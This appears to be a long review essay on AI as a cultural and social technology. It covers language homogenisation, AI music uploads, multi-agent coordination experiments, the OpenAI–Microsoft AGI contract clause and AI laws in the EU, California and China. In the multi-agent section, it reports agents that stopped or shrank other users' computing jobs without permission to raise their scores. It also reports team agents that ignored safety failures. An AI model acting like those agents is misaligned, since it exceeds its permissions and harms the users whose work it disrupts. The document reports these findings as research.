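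Farrell and colleagues think large models give people access to what others have written, as a library does, and also condense and rearrange that material, as a market or a bureaucracy does. On this view, an applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's replies during training.

Farrell and colleagues' claim that models are a cultural technology is about what kind of thing a model is, not how large its social effects will be. Steam power transformed society without being a cultural technology, and they accept that a new cultural technology may change little. Their claim leads them to ask what a model's summaries leave out and who gains from them, rather than how close the model is to a human mind.

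Farrell and Shalizi give a historical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for a more profitable grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked merely technical.

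Farrell and Shalizi expect similar contests over AI summaries. Chinese officials have long used statistics such as GDP to judge provincial administrators, who have responded by manipulating the figures. If senior officials used a language model to assess their juniors, the juniors could tailor their internal documents to the model. Which side would gain depends on the details of the technology and on how people respond to it, so the outcome is hard to predict.

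The account also covers the algorithms that choose which posts people see on social media, since they too use condensed descriptions of people and content. It therefore applies to both narrow and general AI.

### Agents and new mathematics

When Farrell and colleagues wrote their article, they could say that language models were no more agents than library card catalogues, though they allowed that future systems might be. Models now act as agents over many steps. Unlike printing presses, they can also prove theorems, and OpenAI's have solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

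According to the article, intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. In Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell explained that this school considers language models poorly suited to working out the structure of a new and changing world from the data it gives them. Astra did this on a small scale when it worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. It did not set its own goals, but it had several of the abilities that the article attributed only to people, other animals and hypothetical machines.

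A defender of the thesis could reply that social technologies also produce things nobody put into them. A market, for example, arrives at a price that no trader knew in advance. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes result took a large number of agents working together, which makes the process look more like a research institute than a single mind. This reply supports the comparison with institutions but weakens the one with card catalogues, because a catalogue helps a mathematician find a proof that someone has already written, whereas these agents had to find a new one.

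Lederman and Mahowald examined an earlier version of Gopnik's view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They first showed that new text alone does not refute it. A simple program could take a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and swap in another name, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it still has meaning because its words and grammar come from sentences that people wrote.

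New names are harder to explain. A model might draw a bridge, invent a name for it and then answer questions about it by that name. No person has used the name for that drawing, so the model can't have learned the connection from human text. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the simplest explanation is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions in a limited form. Their argument relies on interpretationism, the theory that a system has such states if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A reader who thinks beliefs also require something else, such as consciousness, can accept the examples but reject the conclusion.

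Since co-writing the Science article, Farrell and Shalizi have continued to call it a category error to see large models as early forms of self-motivated agents, while Evans now writes about societies of AI agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect agents to copy themselves, divide up tasks and work with people in shifting groups. They cite the Science article in support of their view that language models are built from human social life, and do not present their paper as a retraction. They want institutions that give agents defined roles, like those of judge and jury. They also doubt that "human scale" is a clear standard for machines, since human intelligence is already partly a property of groups.

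An AI model can be both an agent and a means of spreading information. A newspaper's staff pursue goals and make discoveries, and the newspaper also spreads information that changes how a country talks. Likewise, a model can act as an agent for a mathematician while its output affects the language of people who have never used it. The new mathematics that models have produced is good evidence against the claim that they only pass on what people already know, but it doesn't weaken the case for studying them alongside print and markets.

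### How a phrase enters a community's language

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) explains how wording from a model can become part of the way a community speaks and writes, distinguishing generation, selection, uptake and persistence. This could happen, for example, if teachers in a school district used a chatbot to help write reports for parents.

1. The chatbot generates possible wordings, one of which calls a weakness a "growth area". Its training and the teacher's prompt limit what it is likely to propose.
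2. The teacher selects one, judging it by personal taste and the school's standards.
3. Uptake occurs when the teacher puts the phrase in a report. It also occurs if the teacher later uses the phrase without the chatbot's help.
4. The phrase persists if it stays in circulation, for instance because the school adds it to a template that new teachers use.

A model may produce enormous amounts of text without changing how anyone writes, because a phrase can fail to spread at any point. Institutions have unusual power over whether a phrase lasts, since one line in a template can stay in use long after thousands of private messages are forgotten. When many people use the same few models, they choose from similar suggestions and so push the language in the same direction, while the new expressions that individual speakers invent are more scattered.

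Small effects can add up. If a fraction u of the wording in circulation gives way each year to wording from the chatbot, and a fraction m of that new wording contains the phrase, then:

share next year = (1 − u) × share this year + u × m

Suppose the phrase "growth area" appears in 10% of the district's stock of reusable comments and in 80% of the chatbot comments that teachers accept. Each year, accepted chatbot comments replace 5% of the stock. The share of the stock containing the phrase rises to only 13.5% after one year, which few people would notice, but it reaches about 38% after ten years and 55% after twenty.

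The chatbot may not have caused all of that change. If the phrase was already spreading through teacher training and would have reached 30% in ten years anyway, the chatbot would account for 8 of the 38 percentage points. Liapis and Panagopoulos use the term "counterfactual baseline" for the language that would have existed without the machine. This is the hardest part of their account to apply, because nobody can observe the same district in the same years without chatbots. Researchers could compare it with similar districts that adopted chatbots later, but phrases also spread between districts.

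The change in the school district happens in what people write, so teachers could go on spreading "growth area" for years even if developers stopped training models tomorrow. Model collapse is a different process, which can occur when developers train new models on the output of old ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that doing this indiscriminately makes rarer material disappear from a model's output. Other researchers found that developers can avoid the collapse by adding machine-made data to human data instead of replacing the human data. The two processes can reinforce each other, because the language people keep using becomes training data for later models.

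A system doesn't need broad abilities to influence how people write. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a 2020 experiment by Kenneth Arnold and colleagues in which predictive text like that on phone keyboards led people to write shorter, more predictable picture captions.

### Evidence from texts and speech

Several research teams have estimated how much published or professional writing people produce with the help of language models. Liapis and Panagopoulos collect these results:

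| Text | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% of abstracts processed with a model |
| Peer reviews for several major AI conferences | 2023–2024 | 6.5% to 16.9% of the text possibly modified substantially |
| United Nations press releases | Late 2024 | About 14% of the text model-assisted |
| Corporate press releases | Late 2024 | Up to 24% of the text model-assisted |

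These estimates cover whole bodies of text rather than a few volunteers, so they are good evidence that uptake is common in these professions. They are not directly comparable, because the first counts abstracts and the others count text. "Processed" can mean anything from correcting the grammar to writing a first draft. A scientist can use a model to polish an abstract without changing what it means, so the figures don't establish how far ideas or arguments have changed. All four end in 2024, so they are a poor guide to how much assisted text there is now.

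A preprint by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, which Liapis and Panagopoulos cite in its 2026 version, extends the evidence to speech. Words typical of language models have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. This trend alone could have other causes, since vocabulary also changes for unrelated reasons. But Yakura and colleagues also found experimentally that brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices led people to adopt them. The experiment shows an effect only over a short time, but combined with the longer trend, it makes it likely that chatbots have changed some people's vocabulary, though they may not account for most of the trend.

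Changes in vocabulary may be harmless, but changes in opinion matter more. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, participants wrote with the help of a model configured to favour one side of a debate. This shifted both the arguments in their texts and the attitudes they reported afterwards. The model influenced participants while helping them write, rather than by arguing with them as in the persuasion experiments.

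In experiments by Jess Hohenstein and colleagues, AI-generated reply suggestions changed the emotional tone of conversations and how the partners saw each other. An experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' style towards Western norms. If this happened throughout a country, readers could lose a local way of writing even though no one had set out to replace it. The experiment shows only that a model can push individual writers in that direction.

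### Better stories that are more alike

Help that improves each person's work can make a group's work less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that stories written with access to AI-generated ideas were rated more creative but were more similar to one another.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose four people write stories without help, and readers rate their ideas 4, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. A chatbot then suggests the same idea to each of them, a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives letters from the future, and readers rate it 7. Every writer's rating has risen, but an editor who wanted four different stories now has four about lighthouse keepers. None of the writers would notice the loss of variety unless they read the others' work.

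Other studies that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite found similar effects. One found that writing with an instruction-tuned model, which is further trained to follow requests, made content less varied across writers. Another found that people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas came up with ideas more similar to those of other users.

Variety is valuable in science because a community that agrees too early may stop looking for a better answer. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that temporary diversity of opinion helps prevent this. If every laboratory asked the same model which hypothesis to test first, each might get a sensible suggestion while the field as a whole explored fewer possibilities. Uniformity does little harm in some other settings, such as company press releases.

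Most of the experiments on assisted writing covered single sessions or limited samples. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues (2026) conclude in a synthesis that language models are homogenising human expression and thought, but effects seen in one writing session may not extend to a whole culture. Writers outside a laboratory can reject suggestions, use different models or try to stand out when everyone else sounds the same.

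Developers could also influence how much variety culture keeps. Farrell and colleagues point out that models are most accurate in situations common in their training data, which could make culture more uniform. They suggest building groups of models that have different perspectives and debate one another, which might preserve more variety than a single assistant.

### Many uploads and few listeners

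AI-generated music makes up a much larger share of uploads to the French streaming service Deezer than of listening. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams.

Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts, typically to collect royalties. If that rate still held, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

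The gap between uploads and streams exists partly because the upload figure covers only new tracks, while people can stream anything in the catalogue, including decades of familiar songs. New music by human beginners probably also gets a smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer also removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations and keeps them out of editorial playlists, and had done this to over 42 million tracks by August 2026. So we can't infer from the low share of streams how much AI music people would hear if Deezer treated all tracks alike. In Liapis and Panagopoulos's terms, Deezer is an institution that has intervened at the selection step.

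Other figures from the company suggest that listeners don't reject AI music as firmly as its low share of streams implies. In June, Deezer (2026) reported that 43% of users who switched from other services already had AI tracks in their playlists. One AI song among hundreds is enough for a user to be counted, so this is consistent with the low share of streams. In a survey with a blind test of two AI songs and one real song, 97% of people couldn't tell which was which, so many listeners may not know that they listen to AI music.

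Uptake also seems to be rising. According to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, Deezer received just over 50,000 AI tracks a day in November 2025, and these made up about 0.5% of streams. Since then, daily uploads have grown by roughly 80%, and the share of streams has at least doubled. More fraud could explain some of that growth.

A program that only generates music is narrow if "narrow" means limited to a single task, but such programs now supply about half of the new tracks on a major service. Whether this changes musical culture depends much more on recommendation rules, royalties and listeners' habits than on whether the programs can do other tasks.

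### One agent for everyone, or one each

Agents add another way for AI to affect groups, because they can carry out people's requests as well as suggest words. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) forecasts that some institutions will become mixtures of people and AI, while others will consist only of agents. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a small part of this future. They looked at several people who share something, such as a calendar or a budget, and compared giving each person their own agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone.

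They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five leading models in each. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers want to get their corrections into shared software before a deadline. In a third, a fully booked clinic has to fit in urgent patients and rebook those it displaces. Each request was within the models' abilities, so differences between the arrangements could be attributed to coordination.

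For the results in the table, the separate agents could message one another. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The third shows the percentage of cases in which the clinic booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced patient.

| Setting | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
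|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Shared software | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are both Anthropic models. Each pair of columns shows the same model and differs only in the arrangement. With the shared budget, a single coordinator more than doubled the result. Larger teams had particular trouble with the shared budget because many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

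In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The user's agent almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often completed the order before it had read the message. When the researchers blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

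Separate agents don't always do worse. With stricter instructions about booking urgent patients, the Opus 5 teams in the clinic reached 95%, compared with the coordinator's 84%. A chief agent helped with the computing budget, but giving one agent sole control of the final order barely helped with group meals and trips. No single way of organising agents worked best everywhere, which is also true of human organisations.

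The scores also leave out things that users would care about, such as whether an agent interfered with their work. With the shared budget, agents based on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, and runs in which this happened usually scored higher. People with conflicting interests may also have good reasons to want their own agent, even if a shared one would produce more in total. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the settings to create conflict, so the gaps may be different in real offices and clinics.

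How agents are organised also affects safety when they share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compares single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as someone else's responsibility. The gap between teams and single agents showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. Letting the agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did.

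## How laws, contracts and companies use the categories

Researchers can work without agreeing on what "AGI" means, but the term is harder to leave undefined in a contract that changes the parties' rights once AGI arrives, or in a law that applies only to some companies. OpenAI and Microsoft relied on the term in their partnership for nearly seven years, then dropped the term. Legislators have mostly avoided it and specified the systems they mean in other ways.

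### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that Rebecca Johnson criticises. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to estimate how close a rival is to a threshold that experts cannot agree on. OpenAI also wrote that it expected AI to have a broad impact on society before AGI.

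Microsoft's deal with OpenAI made commercial rights depend on whether a technology counted as AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, while AGI would stay with OpenAI.

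In 2023, VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover any system the board classed as AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, though he saw no legal obstacle. He thought the arrangement could lead to a "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI's charter defined AGI so loosely that the board could defend either declaring it early, which would let OpenAI keep its best technology to itself, or waiting, which would let Microsoft go on selling that technology.

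Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed on a much firmer test. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold is a specific figure, although deciding whether systems "could generate" it still requires a forecast. The test makes little sense as a measure of generality, because a narrow system that ranks advertisements would pass if it earned enough, while a system that could do every human job would fail if competitors sold the same service at cost.

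In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Several of Microsoft's rights still depended on that verification. Six months later, an amendment that OpenAI (2026) described as a simplification replaced most of these terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
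| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

If OpenAI's revenue-share payments came to $5 billion a year (an invented figure), a panel that verified AGI in 2027 instead of 2029 would save the company about $10 billion. Two panels using different definitions could easily verify AGI two years apart.

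Outside verification removed one conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, but it did not make the definition any clearer. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies had not named the panel's members, its criteria or what they meant by AGI. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" but did not give the definition.

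Two months later the payments became "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to an April announcement that doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from this phrase that the clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this in September, when he told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. The companies had replaced it with calendar dates and a cap, which both can check without defining intelligence.

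Lawyers often write "reasonable efforts" into contracts, and judges can apply this vague phrase because they have many earlier cases to compare with the new one. There is no undisputed case of artificial general intelligence, so a panel could have compared OpenAI's system only with people, whom it would resemble in some ways and not in others.

### What company leaders said in 2026

Brockman made his remark about the contract at the press briefing for Astra, after a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He described AGI instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Frederic Lardinois's report for The New Stack, which Siegler quotes. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes another part of his answer, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and notes that he did not call Astra AGI on the company's behalf.

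Six months earlier, an official declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel and could have ended payments to Microsoft, but by September 2026 it would have had neither effect. Siegler concludes that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman had no reason to avoid using it that way.

The term still has some formal uses, however. AGI is still in OpenAI's mission, and the company's charter still contains the promise to stop competing. If AGI is a spiritual concept, it is hard to see how OpenAI, or anyone trying to hold the company to that promise, could tell when it applies.

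Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived" in a post on X on 6 September. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) reports that this was his second such declaration that year, after one in March that cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Between the two, on an earnings call, he dismissed the milestone as senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. By most definitions, "AGI for certain tasks" is a contradiction, since people usually call a system narrow if it is only good at certain tasks. Huang also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. His interest in selling chips is a reason to want evidence for his claim, though it doesn't make the claim wrong.

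Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has dismissed the term AGI for longer. In August 2025 he told CNBC that it was "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025). Around the time of Astra's launch, he called it "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in an interview on the podcast Sources, according to Information Age. The episode page, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, lists "reaching AGI" among the topics.

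Altman still uses the term "AGI". At a preview of Astra for important customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, and called this "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). A person can, without contradiction, think AGI is useless as a threshold and still use the term to describe the sort of ability they have in mind. But customers who hear "AGI-like" may well take it as a claim that a threshold is near.

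Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported in 2025 that they said they would "define what that means" when the time came. Narrowing the goal to research is an improvement, but waiting to define it lets the company write the test after seeing the results.

### Whom the vagueness serves

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think the vagueness is useful to the people who talk about AGI. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that definitions of the term, such as the $100 billion test, mostly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it or the beliefs of a fringe movement. In their account, the term makes a program that is good only at predicting words sound able to fix public services or solve climate change. Investors and governments then commit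 money on that promise, and nobody can hold the companies to it because nobody knows what would fulfil it. Hanna and Bender add that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives had just passed.

The history of the Microsoft clause supports part of this argument. When the companies needed a definition of AGI for a contract, they replaced a description of work with a sum of money. They kept the contractual definition private while OpenAI continued to use the grander one in public. The history fits less well with the idea that vagueness reliably serves those who use the term, because the vagueness exposed both companies to a dispute worth billions, and they paid lawyers to remove it. The Senate also voted 99 to 1 to strike out the ban on state regulation within a month of Hanna and Bender's article. Their description of language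 models as good at one thing confuses the task a model is trained on with the range of tasks it can do.

The best reply to Hanna and Bender is that a shared goal can be useful before it is precise. In Geoffrey Irving's analogy, a driver can follow the signs to London without knowing where the city begins. Similarly, researchers who wanted machines with broad abilities could recognise one another by the term "AGI" long before they could have agreed on a test. Hanna and Bender could accept this and still object to what companies did with the term. A rough goal is enough for choosing research projects, but not for deciding when a payment stops or telling the public that AGI has arrived.

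### Generality in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models". It defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition does not compare models with people. It is much easier to meet than most definitions of AGI, and the models of 2023 already met it.

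The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 to help interpret "significant" and "wide". As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (additions, multiplications and the like) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that exceeds this threshold but can only transcribe speech would not count, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A model below the threshold could still count if it were unusually versatile.

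The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, though providers of openly released models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

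These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act lets the Commission enforce the duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

### Computing power in California, and a proposed federal ban

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", defined as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build weapons that could kill many people. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

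The bill uses computing power to separate the largest models from the rest, but it also requires generality. It defines a foundation model as one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and made adaptable to many tasks. Without the generality requirement, a giant weather model could count as a frontier model.

Legislators like to measure computing power because a developer can calculate it before release and a regulator can check the figure. It is a fair guide to capability when developers use similar methods, but a poorer guide to influence. The two versions of GPT-4o that differed so much in persuasiveness were about the same size, and Kirk and colleagues' method of making a model warmer adds nothing to the total computing power used in training.

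The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would use a list of traits instead. It has not become law. The bill would prohibit superintelligent AI and also systems with certain "precursor" traits, so regulators could act before everyone agreed that superintelligence existed. It is hard to choose traits that current products don't already have, and *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason in November, argues that the bill fails to do so.

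### Social function in California and China

On 13 October, two weeks after signing Senate Bill 53, Newsom approved a very different law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which covers "companion chatbots". California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* defines a companion chatbot as a system that has a natural language interface, gives adaptive and humanlike responses, and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs". The definition does not depend on the size of the model, how it compares with people or how many other tasks it can do.

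The law requires operators to make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027.

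Under California's definition, a chatbot can meet social needs "including by" showing humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. If these are examples, a chatbot that forgets each conversation could still be a companion. If they are requirements, the operator could escape the law by switching off the memory. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* compares the definition with New York's companion law, also from 2025, which refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and to start conversations unprompted. California left those features out, so its definition is slightly broader.

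The exemptions also depend on what a system does. A bot that a company uses only for customer service is exempt, and so is a video-game character that can talk only about the game. A smart speaker is exempt if it neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke emotional responses.

China has taken a similar approach. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for services that simulate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating and engage users emotionally. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing people's social lives or fostering dependence, and required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Emotional interaction is a narrower test than California's, because an assistant may be able to meet social needs without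 offering anything its provider would call emotional.

### Two cases

Consider a start-up that trains a small language model and sells it as a companion. The model has 3 billion parameters, and the start-up trained it on 1 trillion tokens of text. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For this model the total is 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12), or 1.8 × 10^22. That is less than a fifth of the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model and about one five-thousandth of the threshold in Senate Bill 53. If the start-up had trained the model on 6 trillion tokens, the total would have been just above the Commission's threshold, though the product might comfort or flatter its users in the same way.

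A start-up would probably adapt someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes on a model provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Making a model warm and flattering takes far less, so the duties would stay with the original developer, who may know nothing about the companion.

The other case is a leading developer's general assistant. It is sold for work and study, but some users treat it as a friend.

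| Rule | Small model sold as a companion | General assistant used as a companion |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Probably missed | Caught |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Missed | Caught if training exceeded 10^26 operations |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | Caught | Probably caught |
| China's rules on humanlike services | Caught | Depends on whether it engages users emotionally |

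The first two rules apply to the assistant for reasons unrelated to anyone's friendship with it. Senate Bill 53 requires its developer to consider catastrophes, but a developer could comply without asking whether users are becoming dependent. The European rules come a little closer to that concern, because the voluntary code of practice for the largest models includes harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. Separate parts of the AI Act also cover the small companion, since they require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and forbid some kinds of harmful manipulation, whatever the size of the model.

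Senate Bill 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, and a model as small as the companion is unlikely to cause one, so leaving it out is not a failure of the law. But a model too small for the law to cover can still affect its users.

Senate Bill 243 probably covers the assistant because it defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it is a companion. Most people in Kirk and colleagues' survey who sought companionship from AI used general assistants, so a law restricted to products marketed as companions would have missed most of the activity it was meant to regulate.

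The definition leaves companies that don't make companion chatbots unsure whether the law covers them. Before the governor signed the bill, another law firm, Crowell & Moring, warned that it might capture website chatbots and virtual assistants that nobody intended as companions. A shop's chatbot that only handles returns is exempt. If the shop lets it chat about the customer's day, it is no longer used "only" for customer service, and the owner has to ask whether it could meet a social need. A company could also argue that its chatbot meets no such need, citing the trial in which a supportive chatbot reduced students' loneliness no more than a journal did. Developers can calculate in advance whether they will pass 10^26 operations, but a court may have to decide whether a chatbot is capable of meeting social needs.

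None of these four rules would cover the feed-ranking algorithms that changed how Democrats and Republicans felt about one another, because those algorithms don't converse, perform many tasks or need enormous training runs. The European Union regulates them under another law, the Digital Services Act. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of what their algorithms can do.

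## Words that describe social effects more accurately

The European Union's strictest rules for feed-ranking algorithms depend on how many people use a platform, and California's law on companion chatbots depends on whether a chatbot can meet someone's social needs. Lawmakers could write both laws without deciding whether any system is narrow or general. Researchers have coined several terms that might describe AI's social effects better than "narrow" and "general" do, though mostly for other purposes.

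### Five tests for a vocabulary

A vocabulary for social effects should meet five requirements:

1. It should help people predict effects, which is the main reason for having it.
2. It should apply to simple systems as well as broad ones, because feed-ranking algorithms and programs like ELIZA affect people too.
3. It should rest on things that outsiders can observe, such as the number of users or whether a system remembers earlier conversations.
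4. It should separate a model from its deployment, meaning the product, instructions and audience that a company gives it.
5. It should leave open whether the system has a mind.

Deployment matters because a company can build very different products on the same model, such as a search engine or a chatbot. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that the chatbot is a design choice with consequences. A search engine typically lists several sources, which may disagree. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so users may never learn that it left out other views.

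The question of whether AI systems have minds is unlikely to be settled soon, so we might have to wait a long time to use a vocabulary that depends on the answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 survey in which about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers' median estimates were a 1% chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 70% chance that it would exist by 2100.

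People's beliefs about AI minds have effects whether or not those beliefs are true. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) suggests that users may imitate the behaviour of an agent they perceive as conscious, and that widespread belief in conscious AI could lead the public to think AI has moral claims on them.

### Six proposals

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The term is most useful for tracing what products have in common. If a thousand companies build on one model, a fault in it may turn up in all their products.

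But knowing that a product uses a foundation model tells us little about its effects. The original examples include GPT-3, which writes fluent new text, and BERT, which does not, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The term "foundation model" also leaves out ELIZA and any feed-ranking algorithm trained only to rank posts.

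"Transformative AI" instead classifies systems by their potential consequences. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people used the term loosely and proposed three levels. All three require a "practically irreversible" change, meaning one that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

| Level | Where the change occurs | Historical comparison |
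|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | In most important aspects of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | In most aspects of life, and large enough to alter measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

A technology doesn't have to be general to have profound effects. Nuclear weapons have few uses, but they permanently changed how great powers deal with one another. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI surveillance could irreversibly change policing and the power of states without any further technical advance. Their term suits governments planning for long-term change, because they can use it without defining a human-level machine or waiting for one.

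"Transformative" is much less useful for predicting what a new product will do. People who disagree about whether feed-ranking algorithms have permanently changed politics will also disagree about whether to call them transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left racial and gender bias out of their framework because they thought societies could reverse it to a significant degree. By the same rule, a chatbot that made millions of people less willing to apologise would not count as transformative if its developer could undo the effect by retuning it.

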